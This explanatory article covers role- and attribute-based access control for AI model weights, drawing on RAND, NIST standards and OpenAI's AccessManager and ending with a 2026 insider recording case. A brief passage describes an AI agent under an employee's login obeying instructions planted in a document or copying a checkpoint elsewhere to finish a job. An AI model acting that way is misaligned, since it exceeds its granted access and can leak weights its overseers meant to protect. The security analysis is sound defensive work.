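# Role-based and attribute-based access control for model weights and ML infrastructure

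## Who asks for model weights, and what an access decision involves

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may do what with stored information. Companies that train large AI models apply it to model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds to input. A large model often has hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, stored in files much like other data. Researchers, engineers, automated jobs and sometimes outside testers need those files, or something computed from them, to do their work.

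A developer can decide access in several ways. It can attach rights to job roles (role-based access control, or RBAC), or write rules that compare attributes of the person, the file and the circumstances (attribute-based access control, or ABAC). It can also derive rights from relationships such as project membership, impose central labels that nobody may waive, or require a second person's approval. All of these methods are harder to apply in research labs, because people change projects faster than administrators update permissions.

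### Checkpoints and where the copies lie

During training, software saves the weights to disk at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and for a large model it is a folder of files. Training spreads the model over many processors, and the saving routine in *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), part of the widely used training library PyTorch, writes at least one file for each participating process. The library can also load those files on a cluster with a different layout, so they can be used on machines other than the ones that wrote them.

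Permission on "the checkpoint" therefore means permission on perhaps a thousand files, and guarding most of them is not enough. RAND (2024), a US research organization that interviewed 32 experts for a study of weight theft, warns that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model's weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. These models send each input through only some of their parts.

RAND counts five environments that hold weights: training, research on the trained model, internal use, the public interface, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. A typical lab has a copy on the training cluster, another in a storage bucket (a named container in cloud storage), several on the inference servers that answer users, and an untracked one on a machine that a researcher used for convenience. A thief needs only one copy, so the least protected one matters most.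 RAND expects untracked copies even in organizations with fairly good security, and asks them either to block copies that break the rules or to search for them regularly. Laptops should hold no copies, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for developers, likewise recommends keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices.

A thief who takes one full copy of the weights gets the whole model and avoids nearly all of the expense of developing it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model takes only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing time that RAND prices at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The developer also loses the ability to see how the stolen copy is used. In discussing openly released models, NTIA, the US telecommunications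 agency, notes that people who run weights on their own computers are harder to monitor than people who use a model through an interface.

A leak of model weights is also irreversible. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder whose design principles are still standard, discusses cases where detecting a leak can substitute for preventing it. For example, an army that learns its tactical plan has been compromised can draw up another, which makes the stolen one worthless. This doesn't work for weights, because a stolen model works as well as before even if the lab trains a new one. RAND counts at least one such leak, arguably two, among the most capable models of their time, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

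### The kinds of right over weights

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes programs that a customer may call but not read, such as a compiler whose owner charges by the number of statements it compiles. A model behind an interface works the same way, because the user sends and receives text without access to the weight files. Many people in a lab need only this right to *use* the model.

*Reading* the files is a far larger right, because anyone who can read every byte can save a copy elsewhere. Direct read access, in RAND's words, "enables trivial copying", and ordinary file permissions cannot allow reading while forbidding copying. *Copying* creates a second object, which usually takes its permissions from its destination, regardless of the rules on the original. *Moving* is copying followed by deletion of the source, so a log that records only reads, writes and deletions shows much the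 same entries for a move as for someone stealing the weights and then deleting the original.

Changing model weights can cause misbehavior that nobody notices for months, whereas deleting them stops work immediately. On Unix systems, which most clusters run, changing a file requires write permission on the file itself, while deleting it requires write permission on its folder. Anyone who can add files to a shared folder can therefore usually delete a colleague's files from it, unless an administrator has set a special flag on the folder.

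RAND judges that most work with model weights does not require flexible read access to them. People who test a model's answers only need permission to use the model. Fine-tuning, which means further training on new data, can run through two narrow interfaces, one that passes data forward through the model and one that passes gradients (the correction signals of training) back. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, is harder to restrict in this way, as much because of its tools as because of the research itself. RAND concedes that popular interpretability software gives full access to the weights.

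For a lab that wants to withstand insiders, RAND proposes separate limits on how many people hold each access right. Up to 100 people may run arbitrary code on the weights with a cap on output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. These figures are based on expert judgement rather than measurement, and the experts disagreed about how low they should go. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* outlines a similar division of rights called "structured access", in which a regime would determine who may run a model, fine-tune it or build it into third-party applications.

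### An example lab and five requests

The methods are easier to compare using a hypothetical lab, which has 200 researchers on 20 projects and sorts its models into three sensitivity tiers. Tier 1 is for models it has published or could publish, tier 2 is for internal research models, and tier 3 is for the frontier checkpoint and everything fine-tuned from it.

The frontier model has 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, so its weights take up 2 TB. This size is realistic, since the model card of *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Copying 2 TB over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes. A thief who rounds each weight to 4 bits needs to copy only 500 GB, which fits on a laptop's drive. RAND advises defenders to assume that thieves will do this, because models still perform decently at 4 bits.

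Five requests reach the people who guard this checkpoint.

| Request | What the work requires | What plain file permissions hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Read it for interpretability work | Running the model and recording its internal values; sometimes inspecting particular weights | Read on every file, hence a full copy |
| Fine-tune it | Passing data and gradients through the model; saving a new checkpoint | Read on every file, plus write on a folder that may also hold the original |
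| Move it to a second cluster | One copy to one named destination, then deletion of the source | Read and delete at the source, with no tie to the intended destination |
| Export it to an outside evaluator | Often only use through an interface; occasionally a full copy outside the lab | Read, with no limit on where the files go next |
| Delete it | Removal of one checkpoint that nobody needs any longer | Write on the folder, which covers the neighbouring checkpoints too |

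The first four requests all need read access to every file, so a system that recognizes only read and write permissions cannot grant the interpretability request without also allowing the export.

The lab also has a researcher, Ines, who moves from project A to project B. She is still finishing a paper on project A and needs its old results until she submits. She no longer needs to write to A's folders or open checkpoints that A produces after she leaves. If an administrator removes all her access on the day she moves, she can't finish the paper. If the administrator leaves it in place "for now", they will probably never remove it. After a few moves handled this way, Ines can open a large share of the lab's files. Saltzer and Schroeder thought provisions for changing access were at least as important as the rules for who may do what at a given time.

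### The parts of an access decision

Every request has a subject, an object and an action. In NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, from the US standards agency, the subject is whoever or whatever makes the request, the object is the thing to protect, and the action (NIST calls it the operation) is what the subject wants to do with it. Lampson's access matrix puts these in a grid, with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted actions in the cells. A corner of the example lab's matrix might look like this:

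| | Frontier checkpoint | Project A results | Project B results | Model interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, before her move | – | read, write | – | use |
| Ines, after her move | – | read | read, write | use |
| Interpretability researcher | read | – | – | use |
| Transfer service | read, copy, delete | – | – | – |
| Outside evaluator | – | – | – | use |

If each of the 20 projects keeps 50 checkpoints, the matrix for 200 researchers and 1,000 checkpoints has 200,000 cells, nearly all of them empty, so systems store it in pieces. An access control list is a column of the matrix, stored with the object, that lists the subjects who may use it. A capability list is a row, held by the subject, with an unforgeable token for each object the subject may reach. The choice matters when Ines moves. Access control lists make it easy to find out who can open a given checkpoint, but finding out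 what Ines can open requires searching all 1,000 lists.

Some rights let their holders change the access matrix itself. In Lampson's scheme, a subject with "owner" access to an object can give anyone any right over it, and a "copy flag" on a right lets its holder pass that right on (which is different from copying the file). Saltzer and Schroeder show that to determine whether a user named O'Hara could ever get at file X, one must check whether O'Hara is on the file's access list, whether O'Hara can edit that list, whether O'Hara can edit the list of people who may edit it, and so on. Most file systems make the creator of a file its owner, so a researcher who fine-tunes the frontier model owns the resulting tier 3 checkpoint and can share it unless another rule forbids it.

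An empty cell means that access is refused, a policy called default deny. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for it because its mistakes are easier to notice. A researcher will soon complain if an administrator forgets to grant a right, but in a system that allows everything no rule forbids, a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed in normal use. A companion principle, least privilege, holds that each user and program should have only the rights its job requires.

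Suppose the interpretability researcher logs in with a password and a hardware key. The lab's identity service checks both and issues a token, a short-lived signed statement of who she is. This is authentication, and it doesn't determine what she may open. Authorization begins when she asks for file 17 of the frontier checkpoint's 1,000 files. Her command sends the token, the file's name and the action "read" to the storage service, where an enforcement point holds the request and passes its details to a decision point. The decision point looks up the policy and returns "allow" or "deny".

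*Architecture and Builds*, NIST's reference design for networks that trust no request merely because it comes from inside, separates access decisions from their enforcement. A policy engine makes the final decision to grant, deny or revoke access, and enforcement points carry it out. The lab can therefore write one policy for the bucket, the clusters and the inference servers, but it still needs an enforcement point at each, because the policy can't block access to a machine without one.

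If the decision is "allow", the storage service logs the access, gets the decryption key from a key management system, which can run its own check, and sends about 2 GB. Her software then repeats the request for each remaining file. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a check on every access and were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering earlier answers. For example, suppose a manager revokes the researcher's access after file 500. A system that checks each file stops after sending 1 TB. The full transfer takes only 27 minutes, so a system that remembers its first answer for an hour delivers all 2 TB.

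Once the requester receives the weights, the storage service no longer controls them. Saltzer and Schroeder called control after release "putting strings on information" and found it rare and incomplete in the systems of 1975. It is now called information-flow control.

### The adversaries

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, rate a system by the strongest attacker it can likely stop, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. But permission design depends on how an attacker reaches the decision point with a valid identity.

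An outsider who steals an employee's password and a working token can use the permissions in that employee's row of the access matrix, because the decision point treats the thief's requests as the employee's. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them.

RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm. Its examples of leaks include Microsoft AI researchers who accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. In the example lab, someone might carelessly copy a checkpoint to an open folder so that a colleague doesn't have to wait.

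A malicious employee uses rights that the lab granted on purpose, so every check returns "allow". Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in shared systems is an intruder who is otherwise a legitimate user. Such a person may not feel disloyal. RAND describes recruiters who hide whom they work for and fit their story to the target's convictions, such as by telling an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a plan to slow it down.

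An AI agent that works under an employee's login is a newer case, but access control theory has covered programs as well as people for decades. Lampson observed that the reasons for protection are just as strong if one replaces the word "user" with "program". NIST accepts a "non-person entity" as a subject, provided it acts on behalf of a person or organization with the authority to perform the operation. An agent without its own row in the access matrix holds every right its employee holds, including those its task doesn't require, and the log records the employee's name. It can cause harm unintentionally by following instructions planted in a document it reads, or by copying a checkpoint to a more convenient location to finish a job. An agent that summarizes project A's evaluation results needs only read access to those results. If the agent has its own identity, the lab can grant it that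 access and withhold access to the frontier checkpoint, even if the employee who started it may open the checkpoint.

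## The NIST role model applied to a research lab

Role-based access control assigns permissions to named job roles, such as "interpretability researcher", and then assigns people to those roles. An administrator maintains a list of roles instead of thousands of separate cells in the access matrix. NIST developed the reference model, which is now a US standard.

### From a 1992 paper to a standard

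Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, argued against letting the users who control a file decide who else may open it, because employees in many organizations don't own the information they work with. They proposed that an administrator grant roles according to the organization's policy, and that users be unable to pass their rights on. A doctor may prescribe medicine, for example, but can't give that right to a nurse. In the example lab, creating a new checkpoint by fine-tuning the frontier model would not in itself give a researcher the right to share it.

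Under the 1992 model's three rules, a person can act only through an active role, can activate only a role they are authorized to hold, and can carry out only the transactions attached to that role. A transaction is a program together with the data it touches. Ferraiolo and Kuhn preferred transactions to plain read and write permissions because those permissions can't distinguish a bank teller who enters a deposit from a supervisor who corrects one. Both need the same access to the same files and differ only in the program they run. Similarly, an approved transfer of model weights and a theft can require identical file permissions.

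*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) defines a family of models for role-based access control. The base model, RBAC0, contains users, roles, permissions and sessions. RBAC1 adds inheritance between roles, RBAC2 adds constraints such as mutually exclusive roles, and RBAC3 has both. The paper also distinguishes roles from Unix groups. It is easy to list a Unix group's members, but finding out what the group can open generally means searching the entire file system, and the owner of any folder can change the group's access to it. A role's members and permissions should be about equally easy to list, and a few people should control both lists. By this test, a lab that manages its cluster through ordinary Unix groups usually doesn't have roles.

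Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2000) proposed a unified model with four levels, the highest of which required a way to look up each role's permissions. The next draft, *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001), replaced the levels with components that vendors could combine, and made the permission lookup optional because many well-accepted products lacked it. According to NIST, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adopted the model as INCITS 359 on February 11, 2004. ANSI's *Role Based Access Control (RBAC), INCITS 359* lists a 2012 edition, since reaffirmed, as current.

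The optional lookup matters to a lab choosing a product. The 2001 draft requires a system to report who holds a role and which roles a person holds, but it does not require a report of everything Ines can open.

### The model in set notation

The core model starts from four sets: USERS, ROLES, OPS (operations, such as "read") and OBS (objects, such as a checkpoint). The rest follows from these definitions, with function names shortened:

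- **Permissions:** PRMS = 2^(OPS × OBS). A permission is a set of pairs, each joining an operation to an object, such as (read, frontier checkpoint).
- **User assignment:** UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES. This is a list of who holds which role.
- **Permission assignment:** PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES. This is a list of which permissions belong to which role.
- **Sessions:** for a session s that belongs to user u, roles(s) ⊆ {r : (u, r) ∈ UA}. The user switches on some or all of their roles.
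- **Permissions in a session:** perms(s) = {p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s)}. The user gets the combined permissions of the active roles and nothing else.

Both assignment relations are many-to-many, so a person can hold several roles and several roles can include the same permission. For each request, the decision point checks whether the permissions of the session's active roles include the requested pair.

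Sessions let people work with less than their full authority. Sandhu and colleagues describe a user with several windows open, each a separate session with different active roles. The same mechanism would suit an AI agent. Ines could start a session with only her role for reading project A active, and run the agent there. Both the 1996 and the 2001 papers define a user as a human being for simplicity, but note that the concept could extend to autonomous agents.

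A role hierarchy is a partial order on ROLES, written r₁ ≥ r₂ and read "r₁ inherits r₂". Every role inherits itself, inheritance passes along chains, and two different roles can't inherit each other. Permissions flow up to the senior role and membership flows down to the junior one:

- authorized users(r) = {u : (u, r′) ∈ UA for some r′ ≥ r}
- authorized permissions(r) = {p : (p, r′) ∈ PA for some r′ ≤ r}

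Constraints come last. Static separation of duty is a collection of pairs (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. For each pair and every user u, it requires

|authorized roles(u) ∩ rs| < n

so no user may be authorized for n or more of the roles in the set. Dynamic separation of duty has the same form but counts the roles active in a session:

|roles(s) ∩ rs| < n

Ferraiolo and colleagues illustrate the dynamic rule with a shop employee who is both a cashier and a cashier supervisor. The employee may hold both roles, but must drop the cashier role, which closes the cash drawer, before acting as supervisor to approve corrections to that drawer.

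### Seven roles and five requests

The example lab could begin with roles that follow job functions.

| Role | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Lab member | Use the model interface |
| Pretraining researcher | Start, stop and change training and fine-tuning jobs |
| Interpretability researcher | Read the frontier checkpoint |
| Release requester | File a request to move, export or delete a checkpoint |
| Release approver | Approve such a request |
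| Cluster operator | Run the transfer and deletion programs; run the log service |
| Security auditor | Read the logs and the lists of role assignments |

The other six roles inherit "lab member", so the lab grants access to the model interface only once. The second row matches RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, which recommends role-based control over who may start or modify training as a basic protection for AI systems.

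Two static constraints apply. The first is ({release requester, release approver, cluster operator}, 2), which means nobody may hold two of these three roles, so an export takes three people. Setting n to 3 would only forbid holding all three, so one person could file and approve a request and a single colleague could run the program. The second is ({cluster operator, security auditor}, 2), because the operator's log service writes the logs and someone who could alter a log shouldn't review it.

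The interpretability request is the easiest to decide. The researcher activates her role, the decision point finds (read, frontier checkpoint) among the role's permissions, and the transfer begins. The role restricts who may read the files, but she still receives a full copy, as she would under plain file permissions.

Fine-tuning goes through a job service, which reads the weights on the researcher's behalf. The job saves a new checkpoint, which no pair in PA refers to yet. An administrator can add a permission for each new checkpoint by hand, or write one that covers a whole class, such as "all tier 3 checkpoints". Sandhu and colleagues allow for such generic permissions. Generic permissions save work, but a person who needs one tier 3 checkpoint then gets access to all of them.

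Moving the checkpoint requires a requester, an approver and an operator to act in that order. The role model can keep these people separate but can't enforce the order, and Sandhu and colleagues explicitly exclude control over sequences of operations from its scope. If the operator's role included copy permission, the operator could copy the checkpoint without a request. The lab has to instead give the operator permission to run a transfer program that checks for an approved request. Such a program is a transaction in Ferraiolo and Kuhn's sense.

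Export uses the same chain, but a permission pairs an operation with an object and cannot specify a destination. The lab could define a separate export operation for each outside evaluator or leave the destination to the approver's judgement. Deletion fits the model better because the permission (delete, checkpoint 412) covers only that checkpoint.

### Inheritance and the 2007 critique

Suppose the lab adds a "release lead" role that inherits both release requester and release approver. If the software checks only directly assigned roles, a release lead holds one role, satisfies the constraint against holding both, and can approve their own exports. The draft standard prevents this by also counting inherited roles, so nobody can hold the release lead role without violating the constraint. For the same reason, the draft forbids putting two roles from one chain of inheritance into an exclusive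 set.

The dynamic rule has a similar gap, which Li, Byun and Bertino (2007) identified in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*. For example, a lab might forbid activating release requester and release approver together, but have an "export coordinator" role that inherits requester and a "duty manager" role that inherits approver. A user who activates export coordinator and duty manager has the permissions of both requester and approver, although neither is in the session's list of active roles. The standard left it to implementers to decide whether activating a role also activates the roles it inherits. Li, Byun and Bertino inferred from the standard's function definitions that it does not, and recommended that it should whenever users can activate several roles at once.

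The standard's original proposers, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu (2007), replied in the same issue of the journal with *RBAC Standard Rationale*. They called this analysis incomplete and warned that interpreting hierarchies differently in different circumstances would confuse practitioners. They also objected to the critics' statement that a user could not activate an inherited role directly, but the critics had said this only about a hypothetical system with one kind of inheritance. Correcting the statement doesn't close the gap, so a lab that relies on dynamic exclusion should test its software with a pair of senior roles.

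The critique also found a problem with removing inheritance. Imagine a research lead who inherits both pretraining researcher and interpretability researcher, and a pretraining lead who inherits only the former. During a busy fortnight, the lab lets pretraining researchers inherit the interpretability role, then cancels the arrangement. The draft standard allows two outcomes:

- If the software removes inheritance that ran through the cancelled link, the research lead loses interpretability access that they had before the fortnight began.
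- If the software preserves that inheritance, the pretraining lead keeps permission to read the frontier checkpoint, although nobody ever decided to grant it.

Li, Byun and Bertino would store the links that administrators added and recalculate the hierarchy from them. The proposers replied that delegation could handle temporary arrangements and that it wasn't clear the stored links were the best approach. The critics seem right on this point, at least for model weights, because the second outcome leaves behind the kind of access that a lab most wants to find and remove.

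The arguments over sessions were more evenly matched. The critics wanted the standard to accept products that allow only one active role at a time. In those products, combining two sets of permissions requires a new role that everyone can see, whereas under the standard each role a user gains can combine with all their others unless someone writes a rule against it. The standard's defenders replied that single-role sessions lead administrators to build large roles covering whole jobs, or lead users to hold several accounts. Single-role sessions would probably work for the seven roles above, but not for a researcher who has to read project A's results and write to project B's folder, if each project has its own roles.

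The proposers conceded some technical errors. One reversed the direction of inheritance in the formula for authorized permissions. Taken literally, the formula would give every lab member the interpretability researcher's access to the frontier checkpoint.

### What exclusive roles do not guarantee

An exclusion between roles is only a way to ensure that a sensitive task takes several people. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, defines that goal separately, as a requirement that no group of fewer than k users should together hold all n permissions a task needs. Whether exclusive roles achieve this depends on which permissions the roles contain. Suppose an administrator lets pretraining researchers approve the deletion of old checkpoints. A pretraining researcher who is also a release requester can now request a deletion and approve it. The software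 reports no violation because the exclusion between requester and approver is still in force.

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri examined how hard it is to detect such mistakes. Checking that nobody holds two exclusive roles is fast. Checking directly that no k − 1 users together hold all the permissions is coNP-complete. A counterexample is quick to confirm, but every known method of ruling one out can take exponentially long in the worst case. Proving that a set of exclusions achieves the goal for *every* future assignment of users is also coNP-complete, even when the exclusions are simple pairs and the goal is only to stop a single person. They called this result "quite surprising", since researchers had relied on such exclusions for years without asking the question.

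For a lab of 200 people the direct check is easy anyway. A program can confirm that no single person can complete an export by comparing 200 sets of permissions with the list the task needs, and that no two people can by examining 19,900 pairs. The harder proof covers future assignments too, and Li, Tripunitara and Bizri show how to translate it into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing software solves efficiently in most cases. The lab would need to repeat the proof only when it changes the hierarchy or gives a role one of the permissions in question, not when someone joins a team. The problem remains hard when access depends on attributes instead of roles. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) proved, under mild assumptions, that the corresponding problem is coNP-complete in next-generation access control, an attribute-based model, and found that realistic sets of mutually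 exclusive attributes came close to the worst case for their algorithm.

Even a correct set of exclusions does not prevent collusion. Ferraiolo and colleagues say separation of duty is meant to ensure that fraud and major errors require collusion, and they suggest giving the separate tasks to people with different skills or interests to make collusion less likely. If the requester, approver and operator agree to export the frontier checkpoint to a competitor, each uses only permissions the lab intended them to have. The software also checks accounts rather than people, so an outsider with three stolen logins can satisfy the constraint alone.

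Exclusive roles also miss some cases that involve one person acting alone. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri point out that the dynamic rule applies only within a single session. A user who holds both roles can file a request as requester, end the session, and approve the request as approver in a new one. They regard the dynamic rule as a tool for least privilege that doesn't enforce separation of duty at all. Static exclusion prevents this by barring anyone from holding both roles at once, but it doesn't stop someone who changes jobs from holding one after the other. A researcher could file an export request on Monday, give up the requester role on Tuesday to join the release team, and approve the request on Wednesday.

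The lab wants a rule that nobody can approve their own export. Ferraiolo and Kuhn described a similar rule for payments in 1992 and noted that the system would have to check the user's identity as well as their role. The lab's system must record who filed request 88 and compare that name with whoever tries to approve it. This is more flexible than static exclusion because senior researchers can approve one another's requests and still file their own. But it requires a history of each request, which the two assignment relations don't contain. A lab that has only roles can reduce the risk by cancelling a person's open requests whenever it changes their roles.

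### Project roles and the researcher who moves

The seven roles say nothing about projects. Suppose the lab wants researchers to open only their own project's files, and distinguishes three tiers and four rights (use, read, write and delete). A role for every combination gives

20 projects × 3 tiers × 4 rights = 240 roles

for 200 researchers. For comparison, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles, a ratio of roughly 3 percent, and a workshop estimate of 3 to 4 percent for role-based systems in general. At that rate, a lab of 200 would have six to eight roles.

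The lab wouldn't need all 240 roles, since many projects never touch tier 3. But the number grows quickly with each new condition. If read access also depended on whether the researcher was working from the isolated network, the lab would need two versions of every read role, or 60 more roles. This is called role explosion. Jin, Sandhu and Krishnan describe a hospital that has to define a separate "attending doctor" role for each patient. In both cases, the cause is that a permission names fixed objects, so one role can't express "the files of whichever project this person is on".

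Role hierarchies reduce the number of assignments an administrator makes, but not the number of roles. A "project A lead" role can inherit all 12 of project A's roles, but those 12 still have to exist, and each new project adds another 12. If ten projects ended and ten began in a year, administrators would have to retire 120 roles, create 120 others, and decide which permissions each new role included.

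This undermines the main practical argument for roles. Ferraiolo and Kuhn claimed that for an organization with high staff turnover, a role-based policy was "the only logical choice", because an administrator only has to remove a person's old roles and grant new ones. Sandhu and colleagues stated the underlying assumption that an organization's activities change less often than the people who perform them. That is plausible for the work of bank tellers and of the lab's cluster operators and auditors, but much less plausible for research projects, which may last only a few months.

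When Ines moves to project B, the textbook procedure removes all her project A roles, including the one she needs to finish her paper. Removing only the write role is better, but the read role also covers every checkpoint that project A produces after she leaves. The administrator could solve this by adding a role that covers only the older files, but Ines would be its only member, and someone would have to remember to delete her UA entry when she submits the paper, because UA entries have no expiry date.

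### Adding attributes to roles

Kuhn, who co-wrote the 1992 paper, later acknowledged the role explosion and the difficulty of setting up roles. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) describes three ways to combine roles with attributes, such as a person's location or the time of day. In the first, software uses attributes to choose a person's role when they log in. In the second, a role is one more attribute that rules can use, and no longer carries permissions of its own. In the third, called role-centric, a role sets the maximum a person may do, and rules can only reduce it. If P is the set of permissions from the active roles and R is the set that the rules allow, the user gets P ∩ R.

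Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the reduction in roles and rules with ten yes-or-no attributes, four of which rarely change and six of which change often. Covering every combination with roles alone or rules alone could take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Building roles from the four stable attributes and rules from the other six takes at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules. A real organization would use far fewer in either design. INCITS made the approach a companion standard in *Role Based Access Control Policy Enhanced* (INCITS 494, 2012), which says it retains "some" of the administrative advantages of roles.

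In the example lab, the role-centric design would take projects out of the role names. This would leave twelve roles, one for each combination of tier and right, and a separate rule would require the checkpoint to belong to one of the researcher's current projects. The rule could include an exception for Ines: until her paper's deadline, she could read project A files that predate her move. Her access would then end automatically.

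Taking projects out of the roles makes the auditor's job harder. Kuhn and colleagues value roles partly because they show the most that any employee could open. Once the roles no longer mention projects, the most that Ines or anyone else with her role could open is every tier 2 result in the lab. To find out what she can open today, the auditor has to evaluate the rules and trust the records of who is on which project.

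## OpenAI's access system and its insider case

The role model defines what a role permits, but each organization must decide who can add people to a role and how long they stay in it. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), a blog post about the supercomputers that train its models, describes how the company handled these decisions. OpenAI expected its security features to change, so the post is evidence of how the company worked in June 2024 rather than today. Two years later, press reports and a criminal case drew attention to how much else OpenAI's employees could read.

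### AccessManager and the 2024 architecture

OpenAI employees logged in through Microsoft's Entra ID, a central identity service that can require further verification when a login looks risky. Because each person has one identity, a company can cut off a departing employee's access everywhere by disabling one account. Role-based rules limited what research jobs could do on the training clusters.

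OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to handle access requests. An employee requests a role that gives access to a particular resource, and a policy determines who may approve the request. The policy can be strict or flexible, depending on the resource. Access to storage that holds model weights requires approval from more than one person, and grants for sensitive resources expire after a set period unless someone renews them. In the notation of the NIST standard, AccessManager edits UA, the list of who holds which role, and adds expiry dates, which the standard lacks.

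The lead of project A knows whether Ines still needs its results, and an administrator at a central help desk probably doesn't, which is an advantage of sending each request to a different approver. But the lead may find it awkward to refuse a colleague, which is one reason to want a second approver from outside the project.

OpenAI didn't publish how long its grants last. Shorter grants remove unneeded access sooner but make more work for approvers. Suppose each of the example lab's 200 researchers holds five sensitive grants that last 30 days. Approvers then face about 1,000 renewals a month, or 50 per working day, and twice as many decisions if two people must agree to each. Grants of 90 days would cut this work by two-thirds. However, a researcher who changes projects at a random moment would keep the old access for an average of 45 days, compared with 15 days under 30-day grants. Neither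 length does much against a thief, because a grant's holder can read the files repeatedly without asking again, and 30 days is long enough to copy the 2 TB checkpoint 1,600 times.

OpenAI also limited where the weights could go by connecting their storage to its research environment over private links and blocking traffic out of that environment except to approved destinations. It ran detection systems too, but withheld the details. The post introduces its list of protections for weights with "may include", so they may not all have covered every copy. OpenAI also said that exceptions were sometimes vital for research, with other controls to compensate.

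Applied to the example lab's five requests, a system like this would work roughly as follows.

| Request | What the 2024 design would add | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Read the checkpoint | Several approvers and an expiry date | The reader still gets a full copy inside the research environment |
| Fine-tune it | The same approvals for access to the original | Who may open the new checkpoint, unless the job saves it to storage with an equally strict policy |
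| Move it to a second cluster | Approvals for both storage locations | Whether the person deletes the source or makes a third copy |
| Export it to an evaluator | A network block unless the evaluator's address is on the approved list | What the evaluator does with the files |
| Delete it | Approvals for a role that can delete | Which checkpoints the person deletes, if the role covers all the storage |

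The export row improves on plain roles, which can't specify a destination. But if the list applies to the whole environment, adding the evaluator's address lets anyone who can read the weights send them there, unless the lab ties the entry to a single transfer job.

### A language model that suggests roles

OpenAI also connected GPT-4 to AccessManager. When an employee searched for a resource, the model suggested roles that would grant access to it. OpenAI wanted to steer people away from "broad, generic, and over-permissive roles".

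Role explosion partly causes this problem, because narrow roles achieve little if nobody can find them. In a lab with 240 project roles, a researcher who needs project A's tier 2 results may not know that a role exists for exactly that purpose. She asks instead for the broad role she knows a colleague holds, and the approver, who hasn't heard of the narrow role either, agrees.

The model might still suggest a role that is broader than necessary. OpenAI relied on people to catch such mistakes when an employee requested the role and again at multi-party approval, if the role's policy required it. Neither check is very strong, because a broad role works well for the employee and an approver may assume that a recommended role is appropriate. If the broad role also has a more lenient approval policy than the narrow one, fewer people will examine the request.

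Role descriptions can mislead the model too. For example, a role called "evaluation viewer" might have inherited read access to checkpoints long after someone wrote its description. If the search covers every resource in the company, its results can also reveal that a confidential project exists.

Ordinary software could catch the errors of breadth. If a researcher needs permission p, the candidate roles are

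{r : p ∈ authorized permissions(r)}

and a program can rank them by how many other permissions each contains, giving extra weight to those that concern tier 3. A language model is more useful for the step before this, when somebody types "the evals from the spring run" and the system has to work out which p they mean. OpenAI did not say how it divided the work between the model and conventional checks.

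### One repository for most of the code

AccessManager could protect only what OpenAI had put behind a restricted role. A November 2026 Reuters story, which AsiaOne ran as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), described material that was easier to reach. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said it had stored most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack.

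According to the same people, employees had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, including with top executives and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes a separate warning that two employees emailed to top executives about the security of model testing. Executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

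OpenAI told Reuters that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said that the monorepo did not contain all of its code and left out critical details of its models, such as their weights. OpenAI and one of the five sources said that the company had since restricted access to sensitive work. One person told Reuters that the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security infrastructure.

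Nobody in the story disputes that the monorepo held most of the code, and none of the five people is reported as saying that it held weights. The accounts disagree about how much a competitor or a foreign government could learn from the code. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the critics are anonymous and OpenAI has an obvious interest in reassuring people. But OpenAI's own 2024 post listed "algorithmic secrets" alongside weights among the assets that its research environments had to protect. Limits on outgoing traffic can slow the theft of a 2 TB file, but they are nearly useless for protecting a good training method, which may be short enough for an employee to memorize.

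### The recording-device case

On October 9, 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) lists the charge as using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. According to the criminal complaint, OpenAI staff found a recorder around September 30 in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Security footage allegedly showed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or join meetings there.

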